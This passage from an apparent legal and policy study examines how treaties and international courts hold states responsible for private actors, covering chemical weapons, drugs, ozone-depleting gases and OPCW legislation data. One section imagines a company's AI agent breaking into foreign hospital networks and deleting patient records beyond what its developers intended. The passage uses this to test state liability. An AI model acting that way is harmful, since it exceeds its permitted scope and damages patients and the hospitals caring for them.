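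The biological convention is the hardest to classify because it specifies so little about either regulating lawful industry or suppressing illicit actors. The chemical convention sets detailed rules for both, and sometimes both apply to the same firm. A company that makes thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient, has to report its output under Article VI, and its owner faces prosecution under Article VII if any of it becomes mustard gas. Article VII also covers a person who buys thiodiglycol under a false name and never reports anything.

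Resolution 1540 combines the approaches differently. Its ban on non-state actors does not cover a licensed maker of a nerve agent ingredient, but it also requires states to secure the material and control its export, whoever holds it. If the firm leaves drums in an open yard, or sells some to a foreign front company without asking who will use them, it breaks security or export rules that its government should have. The government can enforce those rules without first showing that the firm is a non-state actor.

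### The drug conventions

Drug control has used both approaches for much longer. Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* explains that treaties of 1912 and 1925 required everyone in the supply chain to hold a government licence, and that the 1925 treaty also required them to keep records for inspection. International bodies supervised governments, which in turn dealt with individuals. Lawyers called this "indirect control", and the weapons treaties work in much the same way.

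These early rules covered who could make drugs but not how much. *The international system of narcotics control* (Steinig, 1968) describes what followed. Its author was rapporteur of the International Narcotics Control Board, which now supervises the system. In the 1920s a League of Nations committee found that authorised factories must have been making several times what medicine and science needed. Between 1925 and 1929 at least 100 tons of opium-type drugs passed into illicit traffic, when the world's legitimate need for these and coca-based drugs together was about 39 tons a year. Much of the problem therefore lay with factories that their governments had authorised.

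The 1931 convention added quantity limits:

1. Each government estimated how much of each drug its country would need for medicine and science in the coming year.
2. If a government sent no estimate, an international body made one for it, even if the state had not joined the treaty.
3. No country could make more than its own estimate plus what it needed to fill export orders.
4. If a country's imports exceeded its estimate, the supervising board notified all the others, which had to stop further exports to it.

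By 1936, according to Steinig, traffickers could no longer get supplies from authorised factories, apart from a few grams on forged prescriptions. Clandestine factories appeared instead, but they did not last long in countries with capable governments, so their operators moved to weak states near supplies of raw opium or coca. Steinig had spent a career inside this system and may have judged it favourably, but the account is credible partly because it reports the displacement as well as the success. Diplomats working on weapons noticed the scheme early, and in November 1932 the League's Council requested a study of whether similar controls could work for the arms industry and arms trade.

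States also tried suppression early, with a 1936 treaty that called for heavier penalties for traffickers and for their extradition, but the illicit traffic grew through the 1950s. The 1961 Single Convention then merged most of the earlier treaties, kept the licences and estimates, and extended control to crops. A government that allows opium farming must create an agency to choose the areas, license the farmers and take their entire harvest, which shuts private dealers out of the trade. During the negotiations, states rejected an international body that could revise their estimates without their consent, because they saw it as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

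Twenty-seven years later, in the preamble to its convention on drug trafficking, the United Nations (1988) recorded a "rising trend" in illicit production, demand and traffic. The new treaty concentrated on crime, with articles on offences, jurisdiction, confiscation, extradition, legal assistance and controlled delivery, in which police let a shipment travel under watch to find out who is behind it. It also has articles on materials and equipment and on the labelling of exports, so even a treaty aimed at traffickers relies partly on lawful traders to cooperate.

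Large illicit drug markets have survived these controls. This history suggests that licences combined with quantity limits can stop most leakage from lawful factories, but don't remove demand from people willing to pay. Nerve agents have very few buyers, so a secret maker has much less to gain than a drug producer. But a group planning an attack may need to succeed only once, whereas traffickers need a steady trade to stay in business.

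### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, set falling national limits on the production and consumption of several chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosols. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government needs accurate trade figures to know whether it is complying. The original treaty did not require governments to license traders, but its parties added that requirement later.

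Rich countries had to phase out CFCs first, while developing countries had a ten-year grace period. CFCs therefore stayed cheap in some markets while they were scarce in others. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, has investigated the illegal trade undercover since the 1990s. Its history *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) found that one common CFC cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the European Union, where dealers passed it off as recycled.

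*ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a study commissioned by the treaty's parties, concluded that neither the drafters nor the enforcement agencies had foreseen a black market. It estimated illegal trade in the mid-1990s at up to 20,000 tonnes a year, more than 12 per cent of world production. The parties responded in 1997 by adding *Article 4B* (Ozone Secretariat), which requires each party to license imports and exports of controlled substances. Each party must also report to the Secretariat, the office that administers the treaty, within three months of starting its licensing system. The licensing requirement covers used and recycled gas as well as new, which matters because smugglers had been using the recycling exemption as cover.

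Licensing added a list of legitimate traders and a way to check their shipments, but it did not end the smuggling. Nearly a decade after the amendment, Brack and colleagues estimated illegal trade at 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade. The import and export figures that governments reported for CFCs differed by almost 13 per cent on average, though bad record-keeping probably explained some of the gap. Many countries had no export licences, and customs departments rarely checked their import records against the exporting country's figures.

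Under the Montreal Protocol, states have to report that they have a licensing system, but nobody independently checks that it works. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/10*, which the parties adopted in November 2025, recorded that 162 of the 169 states then bound by the 2016 rules on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced many CFCs, had reported a licensing system for them. But the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) summarises a Secretariat review of 100 national systems, which found that only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, although the treaty requires this of every party, and only 29 issued a separate licence for each shipment.

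Governments may also have a reason not to report the violations they detect. The Ozone Secretariat's *Outcomes of the informal meeting on facilitating implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) records a suggestion from participants that states report few smuggling cases because each case might make their licensing look weak, even though a seizure could equally be a sign that the licensing works.

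Article 4B does not require states to prosecute anyone, but some did so under their own laws. The United States set up a task force in 1995, and between 1998 and mid-2003 its cases led to 119 guilty pleas and convictions and prison sentences totalling 76 years. The Environmental Investigation Agency says this created an effective deterrent. Smuggling into the United States and Europe declined in the late 1990s, but Brack and colleagues also point to tighter regulation and falling demand, so it is unclear how much the prosecutions contributed.

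The parties attribute the successful phase-out of most controlled substances largely to licensing. But they were judging their own work, and the European Union and the United States had banned nearly all CFC production by 1996, before the treaty required licences. Licensing may deserve more of the credit in developing countries, which phased the gases out later. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties tried in November 2026 to improve licensing and strengthen measures against illegal trade, but could not agree even on voluntary tools.

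### When the lawful producer is also the danger

A chemical company can supply ink makers for decades while owning most of what it would need to make mustard gas. A criminal law might not apply to the company until it had made a weapon. Drafters have mostly dealt with such firms through purpose tests, quantity limits and reporting thresholds.

A purpose test permits an activity for some ends and forbids it for others. Examples are the chemical convention's general purpose criterion and Article 4 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, which limits drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Such tests cover products not yet invented, but officials often have to rely on what a firm says its purpose is. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British-based company to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency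 considers it unfeasible that Russia recycled that much, because the country was still making new CFCs and offered no incentive to recover old ones.

A purpose exemption can also rest on a mistaken technical assumption. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, on the premise that the process consumes them entirely. But NRDC, an American environmental group, points out that plants making HCFC-22, a common feedstock, also produce HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23 than governments report. Checking the stated purpose of the HCFC-22 would not have revealed this, because the firms may have been honest about it.

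An inspector can find a breach of a quantity limit without working out anyone's intentions. The chemical convention's one-tonne national ceiling on the most dangerous chemicals works this way, as do the drug estimates. These limits are useful only where the amount is a good guide to the danger. That is broadly true of plutonium and sarin, but much less true of pathogens, because they reproduce.

Reporting thresholds spare small firms paperwork, but they also show evaders how much they can produce without reporting it. The chemical convention's three-year look-back makes such evasion harder. Staying below the convention's threshold also does not make production legal. A laboratory that makes 50 grams of sarin a year for medical research need not be declared, but if it made the same amount to poison somebody, it would be making a chemical weapon.

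All three devices work better against diversion than against carelessness. A firm can have an honest purpose, stay within its quota and file every return, and still let a thief in or cause an accident. The nuclear material convention goes furthest in addressing carelessness, through the security duties that states are expected to place on licence holders. AI developers may be more like reactor operators than traffickers, so a purpose test would catch few of them. A threshold based on training compute, which many AI proposals use, could identify which developers to supervise, but the treaty would still have to specify what precautions they must take.

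## What courts have held when a state fails to control private actors

No international court seems to have ruled on whether a government did enough to stop a private person from making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. But courts have ruled on how governments dealt with private polluters, an embassy seizure, a genocide and the financing of armed groups. These rulings are the best available guide to how much a state must do under a loosely worded duty such as the Biological Weapons Convention's requirement to take "any necessary measures".

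### The state's own failure

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility, which set out when a state has broken international law. Under Article 2, a state does so when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. That conduct can be a failure to act, and the commission writes in its commentary that cases about failures to act are at least as common as cases about actions.

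A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries, courts and police, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It also becomes responsible for a private act if it later adopts that act as its own. Other private conduct is generally not attributed to the state, even if the person is a citizen or the company is based there. The commentary, reprinted in a United Nations collection with later court decisions, explains that this rule limits responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and respects people's freedom to act on their own account.

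The state may still be responsible for failing to prevent or punish the private act. In 1923 gunmen in Greece killed members of an international commission marking the border with Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice.

The Articles do not specify how careful a state must be, because this depends on the obligation in question. A claimant has to find the duty and its standard of care in a treaty or in customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Courts rely on the Articles even though they are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only commended them to governments' attention and left their future status open, according to Bodansky and Crook's *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*.

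### Fumes, mines and hostages

In the Trail Smelter case, sulphur dioxide from a private company's smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state "when the case is of serious consequence" and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal had already awarded $78,000 in damages, and it now imposed emission controls on the smelter. It did not examine how careful Canada had been, so the decision does not settle how much a state must do to prevent such injury.

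In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) never established who had laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case it held in 1949 that Albania was responsible because it "knew, or must have known" about them and warned nobody. The judges reasoned that Albania had watched the strait so closely that nobody could have laid mines there unnoticed. Albania's control of the waters would not have been enough on its own to show that it knew. The Court also let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because a foreign victim can rarely collect proof inside another state's territory. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

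In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that the militants had not initially acted for the Iranian state, but that Iran had breached its duty to protect diplomats. Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's calls for help that it needed protection, and had the means to act, but did nothing. The Court also held that after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and the government decided to maintain it, the militants' conduct became an act of the Iranian state, which made Iran responsible for the occupation itself.

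### The duty to prevent genocide

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia sued Serbia, which had armed and financed these forces. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not directed or effectively controlled the killings, so the genocide was not Serbia's act. But the court held that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention by failing to try to prevent the genocide and by failing to help bring the perpetrators to justice.

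The Court held that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide. How much this requires depends largely on the state's ability to influence the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia had close military and political links with the Bosnian Serb forces, so it had to do more than a distant country would. Its duty began as soon as it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Serbia could not excuse its inaction by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

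The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation, however, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have prevented the genocide by trying to stop it. The Court also said it was not setting general rules for every treaty that includes a duty to prevent something. The judgment can therefore help interpret "prohibit and prevent" in the Biological Weapons Convention only by analogy, though that analogy would count against a government that ignored reports of a secret anthrax laboratory.

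### Permits for paper mills and seabed mines

Two later rulings concerned lawful companies whose work might cause harm. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and one of them began operating in November 2007. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before issuing the permits, but it did not. According to the ICJ's summary of its judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the Court found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under the treaty.

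The Court voted 11 to 3 to reject Argentina's claim that Uruguay had also failed to protect the river. The judges said that due diligence requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", as well as an environmental impact assessment for projects that may harm a neighbour. But Argentina had no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill had damaged the river, and it had not shown that the mill's discharges exceeded the commission's water quality limits. The Court refused to order compensation or the dismantling of the mill, and treated its finding of a procedural breach as sufficient redress.

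Argentina won its claim about the duty that was easiest to check. A claimant under the Chemical Weapons Convention might likewise find it easier to prove that a government missed a declaration deadline than to prove that its inspections were inadequate.

The second ruling concerned mining on the international seabed, which a private company can do only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, wanted to know whether it would have to pay for damage caused by a company it sponsored. The law of the sea convention gives sponsors a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsor must make the best possible efforts to secure compliance but does not have to guarantee it. The sponsor must pass laws and supervise the company, and a contract with the company is not enough.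 It must take more care when the work is riskier, and it fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The opinion therefore supports reading the similar phrase in the Chemical Weapons Convention, "necessary measures to ensure", as a duty of effort too.

If the sponsoring state has done everything required and the contractor still causes damage, the state owes nothing. The contractor must pay, but it may not have enough money. The chamber recognised this gap but found that the state had no duty to cover the shortfall, and suggested a trust fund instead. Stricter supervision could make such losses rarer, but a duty of effort will still leave some victims without a solvent party to claim from.

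### Ukraine's requests to investigate

The 1999 convention against terrorist financing resembles the weapons treaties more closely because it obliges states to criminalise private conduct, investigate suspects, and extradite or prosecute them. Ukraine sued Russia under it in January 2017, claiming that people in Russia were raising money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine and that the Russian authorities had done nothing about it.

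The ICJ (2024) first narrowed the case by reading "funds" in the convention to mean resources provided for their monetary value. This excluded weapons and training camps, which were much of what Ukraine had complained about. The Court also confirmed that states must act against financing by any person, including their own officials, although the convention does not cover financing by a state as such.

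The judges then asked how much evidence a state must have before each duty applies. A state has to freeze money only if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the money is meant for terrorism. The convention does not contain this test, but the Court found support for it in Russia's own law and in the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Some of Ukraine's letters had named people and bank accounts, but they described the alleged terrorist acts too vaguely to meet the test, so Russia did not have to freeze the accounts.

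The duty to investigate requires much less evidence. A state must investigate once it receives information that someone alleged to have financed terrorism may be in its territory, because an investigation is meant to find out whether the allegation is true. The information can come from any credible source, inside or outside government. The ICJ's *Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024) adds that states need not investigate unsubstantiated allegations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Human Rights Reparations and Fact-Finding Quandaries in the 2024 ICJ Judgments* identifies three diplomatic notes from Ukraine as the basis for the Court's finding that Russia had breached this duty.

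That finding passed by 13 votes to 2. The Court rejected Ukraine's other claims under the financing convention by 10 votes to 5, according to the ICJ's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024). Ukraine received no compensation, and Brick Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, treated the outcome as a Russian victory in *Russia prevails in the ICJ* (2024). Still, Ukraine proved a breach without having to prove that anyone had committed the underlying crime. A weapons treaty with a similarly worded duty would let one state hold another responsible for ignoring a credible report about a suspect, even if nobody found a weapon.

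### Governments and private emitters

In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice considered greenhouse gas emissions from private companies whose activities are mostly lawful. It said that a government may be responsible if it takes no legislative or regulatory measures to limit these emissions. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for what private companies emit. The Court replied that the emissions need not be attributed to the state, because the possible wrong is the state's own failure to regulate. It added that granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, or subsidising those fuels, may also form part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate.

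Savaresi and McVey (2025) write in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that the opinion could have far-reaching consequences for how private emitters are regulated. The opinion does not bind any state the way a judgment does. It also rests on environmental law, so it does not establish a similar duty to regulate every dangerous industry.

### What raises or lowers the standard

A state's knowledge matters in nearly all these cases, and a government can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out. Albania "must have known" about the mines, and Serbia should have learned of the risk of genocide. In the climate opinion, the Court said states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, as far as their capabilities allow, and may not delay preventive action merely because the science is uncertain. When scientists generally agree that serious harm is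 highly probable, the standard becomes more demanding for every state.

The seriousness of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A court could therefore expect a government to impose strict controls on a laboratory that works with smallpox, even if an escape were unlikely. It would probably expect much less of the same government in regulating a factory that might pollute a stream.

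The two advisory opinions differ somewhat on how much a state's capacity matters. In 2025 the Court treated a state's means as a key factor and expected more of rich countries, though it said that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. The seabed chamber made some allowance for poorer states in applying precaution, but held that the general duties are the same for all sponsoring states. It feared that companies would otherwise move to states with weaker obligations. This concern seems relevant to any industry that can relocate easily.

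Courts also consider what a state does beyond passing laws. The climate opinion calls for administrative procedures, monitoring and enforcement, and for states to use readily available technology that reduces a risk. Non-binding technical standards can help show what a careful government would have done.

### Causation, standing and jurisdiction

A claimant can prove a breach without showing that the state's failure caused damage, unless the particular duty requires damage, but it must show that the failure caused damage to obtain compensation. The Court looks for "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Other causes do not automatically free the state from paying, but the Court will not presume causation. The claimant must also prove the facts. In Ukraine's case against Russia, the Court asked for convincing evidence, a lower standard than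 it applies to charges of genocide.

A state that has suffered damage can normally bring a claim. In the climate opinion, the Court held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to all other states, or to all parties to the relevant treaty, so a state can bring a claim even if it has not been specially harmed. A court might accept the same argument for a ban on biological weapons, because every party has an interest in the ban, but it would have to decide that separately.

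Jurisdiction is often the hardest condition to meet, because the ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can consent through a general declaration, a special agreement or a clause in a treaty. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court could not consider Argentina's complaints about noise and bad smells because the river treaty did not cover them. In its summary of Ukraine's case, the ICJ (2024) likewise explained that its jurisdiction came from the dispute clauses of two treaties, so it was not ruling on Russia's alleged aggression.

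The chemical and biological weapons conventions offer no comparable route to the ICJ. Under the chemical convention, a dispute can go to the ICJ only if the parties to it agree. The biological convention lets a party complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The scarcity of rulings on private weapons work is therefore poor evidence that states have done enough to prevent it.

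### If a private AI system damages computers abroad

Suppose a private company trains an AI agent to find flaws in software. The agent breaks into hospital networks in another country and deletes patient records, although nobody at the company wanted this to happen. The victim state wants to hold the company's home state responsible, and no AI treaty exists. A court would have to ask at least the following:

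1. Have both states consented to its jurisdiction? The United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based, do not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Without a suitable treaty clause or a special agreement, a case against either would end here.

2. Did the home state carry out or direct the attack? If its military operated the agent, the attack would be the state's own act. If a company operated it, the victim would have to prove state direction or control, and Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, stress how demanding this test is. Financing and equipping a group, and even choosing its targets, may not be enough. They also argue that the system's autonomy makes no difference to these rules. In the example, the company acted for itself, so the claim depends on what its government failed to do.

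3. Did the home state owe a duty that covers this kind of harm? The victim could cite Corfu Channel, where the Court held that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. But deleted records are unlike mines or polluted air, and governments disagree about how the rule applies to computers. France and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation, while Britain and Israel have questioned whether a binding rule exists.

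4. What did the government know, and when? The court would look for failed safety tests, earlier incidents and warnings from employees or outside researchers. It could also ask whether a careful government would have obtained such information.

5. What could the government have done, and did it do it? It might have required testing before release, inspected the company's security or ordered it to shut the agent down. If officials lacked the legal power, that alone would be no excuse. The court would consider the country's resources and the safeguards that other governments already required.

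6. Did the failure cause the damage? The victim must answer this if it wants compensation. If the hospitals had ignored a security update for a year, the home state would argue that they were partly to blame.

The victim's case would be strongest if an independent tester had warned the home government weeks earlier that the agent was attacking outside computers, and officials had ignored the warning. Iran similarly failed to act after the embassy called for help. The claim would probably fail if nobody outside the company could reasonably have foreseen the attack and the government enforced sensible rules.

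The facts may also be hard to establish. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI systems are opaque and that several companies may contribute to a single product. One company may train a model in the United States and another may adapt it in Southeast Asia, where it gives bad medical advice. The victim might then have to show which company's work caused the harm before identifying which government should have prevented it.

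Much of this would be easier if a treaty required each state to license the most capable AI systems, have them tested before release and investigate credible reports of dangerous behaviour. The victim state would not need to find a duty in customary law. It could ask whether the home state had issued a licence, seen the test results and opened an investigation, and it could prove a breach even if no computer had been damaged. The treaty could also give every party the right to complain and to take disputes to court.

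Drafters would still have to define terms carefully. Ukraine lost a large part of its case because the court interpreted "funds" narrowly, and a treaty that regulated only companies that "train" AI models might miss those that modify or operate them. The treaty alone also would not compensate the hospitals if their attacker's home state had met all its duties and the company was bankrupt. Tran looks to other fields for ways to cover such losses, including strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and shared compensation funds.

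### Can governments follow such a vague standard?

One objection to the due diligence standard is that governments learn what it required of them only after something has gone wrong. The ICJ acknowledged in its climate opinion that applying the standard "may be a complex operation", because its content varies between states and changes over time. These rulings don't specify how many AI inspectors a government should hire or which test results should block a release.

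This objection is particularly strong for AI. The Court demanded stringent care over greenhouse gases because scientists had established that these gases cause serious harm. Tran writes that the probability and severity of AI risks are much less certain, and that harmful behaviour may appear only after a system is in use. Two governments could draw different conclusions from the same evidence and both claim to have acted reasonably. Britain and Israel have questioned whether the duty applies in cyberspace, and states may likewise disagree about whether it applies to AI.

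Still, the standard has been clear enough for courts to condemn governments that did nothing, such as Iran, which ignored calls for help, and Russia, which failed to investigate credible information. Courts have also made the standard more precise by borrowing detailed rules from elsewhere, such as the water quality limits in *Pulp Mills* and the financial recommendations in Ukraine's case. AI testing standards could serve the same purpose if governments came to accept them.

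The sceptics are right that a duty of care alone would give AI regulators too little guidance. A treaty could specify licences, tests and deadlines, and keep the general duty for dangers its drafters did not foresee. A state that met every deadline but ignored a credible warning would still breach the treaty.

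## What states report about their own laws

A court deciding whether a government had taken reasonable care would probably start with that government's laws. The only worldwide records of these laws rely mainly on governments' own reports. The OPCW keeps the most detailed record, for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1540 Committee keeps another on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to fill in annual forms.

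### How the OPCW counts chemical weapons laws

Every year OPCW staff send each party a diplomatic note asking for updates on its legislation, with one table to fill in on the initial measures and another on the additional measures for states with declarable industry. Staff compare the answers with earlier ones, query any discrepancies and sort states into three groups: those whose laws cover all the initial measures, those whose laws cover some, and those with no legislation. If a state does not reply, its previous status generally stands, so a country that had weakened its law and stopped answering could stay in the first group for years.

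In July 2025, OPCW counted 166 of the 193 parties as having some implementing legislation. The laws of 130 parties covered all the initial measures, and those of 36 covered some. The other 27 had reported having no law or had supplied no information. By March 2026, the first group had grown to 131 and the last had shrunk to 26, while the second remained at 36 (OPCW, 2026). The change is probably due to the Marshall Islands, which had no legislation in the July count and adopted a law in September 2025.

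A state in the third group may have no ban on chemical weapons, or it may have one in its penal code that has not been reported to the OPCW. OPCW staff cannot easily tell which, because the states in this group are the least likely to answer. Nine of the 27 replied to the 2025 request, compared with 14 of the 29 states in the group a year earlier.

### Changes since 2013

The parties agreed on the present criteria in 2013, so that year is the usual starting point for comparisons.

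| What states have reported | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any implementing legislation | 142 | 166 |
| All initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Full definition of "chemical weapons" | 123 | 148 |
| Full definition of "purposes not prohibited" | 96 | 139 |
| Criminal law that applies to nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Legal basis for issuing regulations | 95 | 142 |
| Control regime for initial industry declarations | 177 | 159 |
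| Licensing of Schedule 1 production | 93 | 114 |
| Inspectors' access to plants | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

The definition of permitted purposes may matter most in this table, because the general purpose criterion depends on it. Fifty-four parties had not reported a full definition as of July 2025. A court in one of those countries may have to rely on the lists of chemicals alone, unless it can take the definition from the treaty or another law.

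The count of 130 understates how many states can prosecute violations. In all, 153 parties reported laws that ban everything Article I prohibits, and 150 reported penalties for breaking those bans. A state can lack part of the full set, such as rules on reporting imports, and still be able to try someone for making sarin.

One figure in the table, the number of states with a control regime for initial industry declarations, fell from 177 to 159. Eighteen parliaments are unlikely to have repealed such rules, so the drop more likely comes from a change in how states answered or how staff classified the answers. The industry totals are also hard to reconcile. OPCW lists 126 states as having at least one additional measure, but 127 as having full confidentiality rules, which are one of those measures.

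Some of the growth since 2013 may come from increased reporting. Only 53 states answered the OPCW's request in 2014, compared with 140 in 2024 and 136 in 2025, and some of the later replies may have described laws that had existed for years. The Philippines and Samoa, for instance, moved into the top group in 2025 after staff reviewed each country's latest submissions and what they knew of its legal framework. Such a move does not necessarily mean that a country has recently passed a new law.

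States can also lose track of their own laws. In 2025, some governments reported less complete legislation than they had before, and some of them corrected their answers when OPCW staff asked. The OPCW blames the inconsistencies partly on poor record-keeping. Since 2020, states have been able to use an online platform that shows their earlier answers, but only 40 per cent of the 2025 submissions came through it.

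OPCW staff can check some of these claims by reading the laws. By July 2025, 159 states had sent the text of some or all of their measures, so the OPCW had no text from the government for at least seven of the 166 states with reported legislation. The count also doesn't measure enforcement, so Yemen, despite years of civil war, is in the top group along with Japan.

### Regional differences

| Region | Parties | All initial measures | No reported legislation | Sent an update in 2024–25 | Confirmed the 2020 changes to Schedule 1 |
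|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 0 | 29 | 21 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 7 | 36 | 19 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 4 | 23 | 17 |
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 16 | 30 | 13 |

More than half of the states with no reported legislation are in Africa. Differences in wealth explain only part of this pattern. Burundi and the Central African Republic have reported all the initial measures, while Iceland, Kuwait and San Marino have reported only some. A rich country with few chemical plants may see little urgency in passing such laws, and the OPCW notes that the three western states with gaps still struggle to prioritize this legislation.

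### The 2020 additions to Schedule 1

The last column shows how long a small update can take. The changes, which included adding Novichok nerve agents, bound every party from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that they had legal effect in 82 states, which had either amended their rules or not needed to. Another 12 states were still working on amendments.

The remaining 99 include all the states with no reported legislation, which had nothing to amend, as well as states that had not acted and states that had acted but not told the OPCW. In Eastern Europe, all 23 parties have a full set of laws, but only 12 had confirmed the update. Worldwide, at least 48 of the 130 states in the top group had not confirmed it.

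How quickly a country's law reflects changes to the schedules depends largely on how it refers to them. The OPCW found at least four methods: copying the lists into the statute, copying them into regulations, adding the chemicals to a national control list, and referring directly to the treaty's annex. Only a direct reference needs no national update, and a minister can usually amend a regulation faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

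In a state that has not updated its list of chemicals, making Novichok as a weapon is still a crime if the law includes the general purpose criterion. But the state's licensing and reporting rules may cover only the chemicals on the old list, so a laboratory could hold a newly listed agent without the permit the treaty now calls for.

### Industry laws and industry declarations

Annual declarations offer evidence of what states with a chemical industry do beyond passing laws, because a government can hardly compile the declarations without getting data from companies. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists which states submitted them and when.

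The legislative count probably overstates the gap in licensing of Schedule 1 production. Only 114 states report a full licensing law, but just 24 declared Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, and all 24 were in the top group for initial measures in July 2025. Many of the states without a licensing law probably have no such facility to license, although a government without such a law would also have difficulty finding out.

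The wider industry declarations are less reassuring, because 13 of the 90 states that reported declarable activities for 2024 lacked a full set of initial measures in the July 2025 count of laws. Eleven of the 13, including Nigeria, Kuwait and Venezuela, had partial legislation. The other two, Kenya and Libya, had reported none. Kenya still filed on time for both 2024 and 2025. Its officials may be relying on voluntary returns or on some other statute, and might then have no penalty to impose on a company that refused to answer.

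Conversely, 44 of the 130 states with all the initial measures sent no declaration for 2024. Many of them may have had nothing to declare, but only 11 states worldwide sent a formal nil declaration, so a missing declaration usually doesn't show whether a state had anything to declare.

Filing on time is a poor measure of whether a state's law is sound. Of the 90 states with something to declare, 21 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. Belgium was one day late, and Kuwait almost a year. For activities in 2025, 66 states with something to declare filed on time, compared with 69 the year before. A filing doesn't prove that its figures are right, but it is still stronger evidence than a ticked box about legislation, because it shows that an office collected figures and sent them.

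### How long until every party has a full set of laws?

Between 2013 and July 2025, the number of parties with all the initial measures rose from 107 to 130, or about 1.9 a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 parties would need about 33 more years, until around 2058.

The date depends heavily on what one counts. If the goal were for every party to have at least some legislation, the same method would give a much earlier date, about 2039. The number of parties with some legislation rose by 24 in 12 years, and 27 still had none.

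A steady pace is a doubtful assumption in either case. The states that found legislation easiest have presumably already passed it, which suggests that progress will slow. But 59 of the 63 states had told the OPCW that they had a draft, and several could pass theirs in the same year. Part of the past increase also came from better reporting, which will stop adding to the total once every state has described its laws. The two totals also cover slightly different groups of countries, because the 2013 figures include 189 parties rather than 193.

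The calculation also gives every state equal weight. A law in the Marshall Islands adds one to the count, as would a law in Nigeria, which has declarable chemical activity. A state that has completed its laws may also have to amend them later, as the changes to Schedule 1 showed. The figure of thirty-three years is therefore better read as a sign that the present rate is slow than as a forecast.

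### Reports under Resolution 1540

The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) reports that 185 states had submitted a first report under Resolution 1540 and eight had not. The total had not changed since March 2022, when Mozambique's report brought it to 185, according to a United Nations statement to the Council. The committee wrote to the eight states in June 2024 and met with several of them, but none had submitted a report by August 2025.

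A first report is a poor guide to a state's current laws unless the state updates it. By August 2025, 185 states had sent 539 reports in all, an average of fewer than two follow-up reports each in 21 years. Some states have reported many times, while others have reported only once, in many cases in the resolution's early years. Two states sent additional information between the committee's briefings of March 2024 and August 2025.

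The committee's experts use these reports, along with other official information, to fill in the 1540 matrix, a table of each state's laws and controls. A mark in a cell means that they found a relevant law or action, not that the state has fully met its obligation. A blank cell may mean that the state has no such law, has one it never reported, or has nothing for the law to cover. For example, a country with no nuclear material has little reason to write rules for storing it.

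In its comprehensive review of 2021 to 2022, the committee added up the marks for all states. It found 77 per cent of the possible measures in place for prohibitions on non-state actors, 51 per cent for border and export controls, and 40 per cent for accounting for and securing materials. This order is unsurprising, because border controls and secure storage need far more staff than a ban does.

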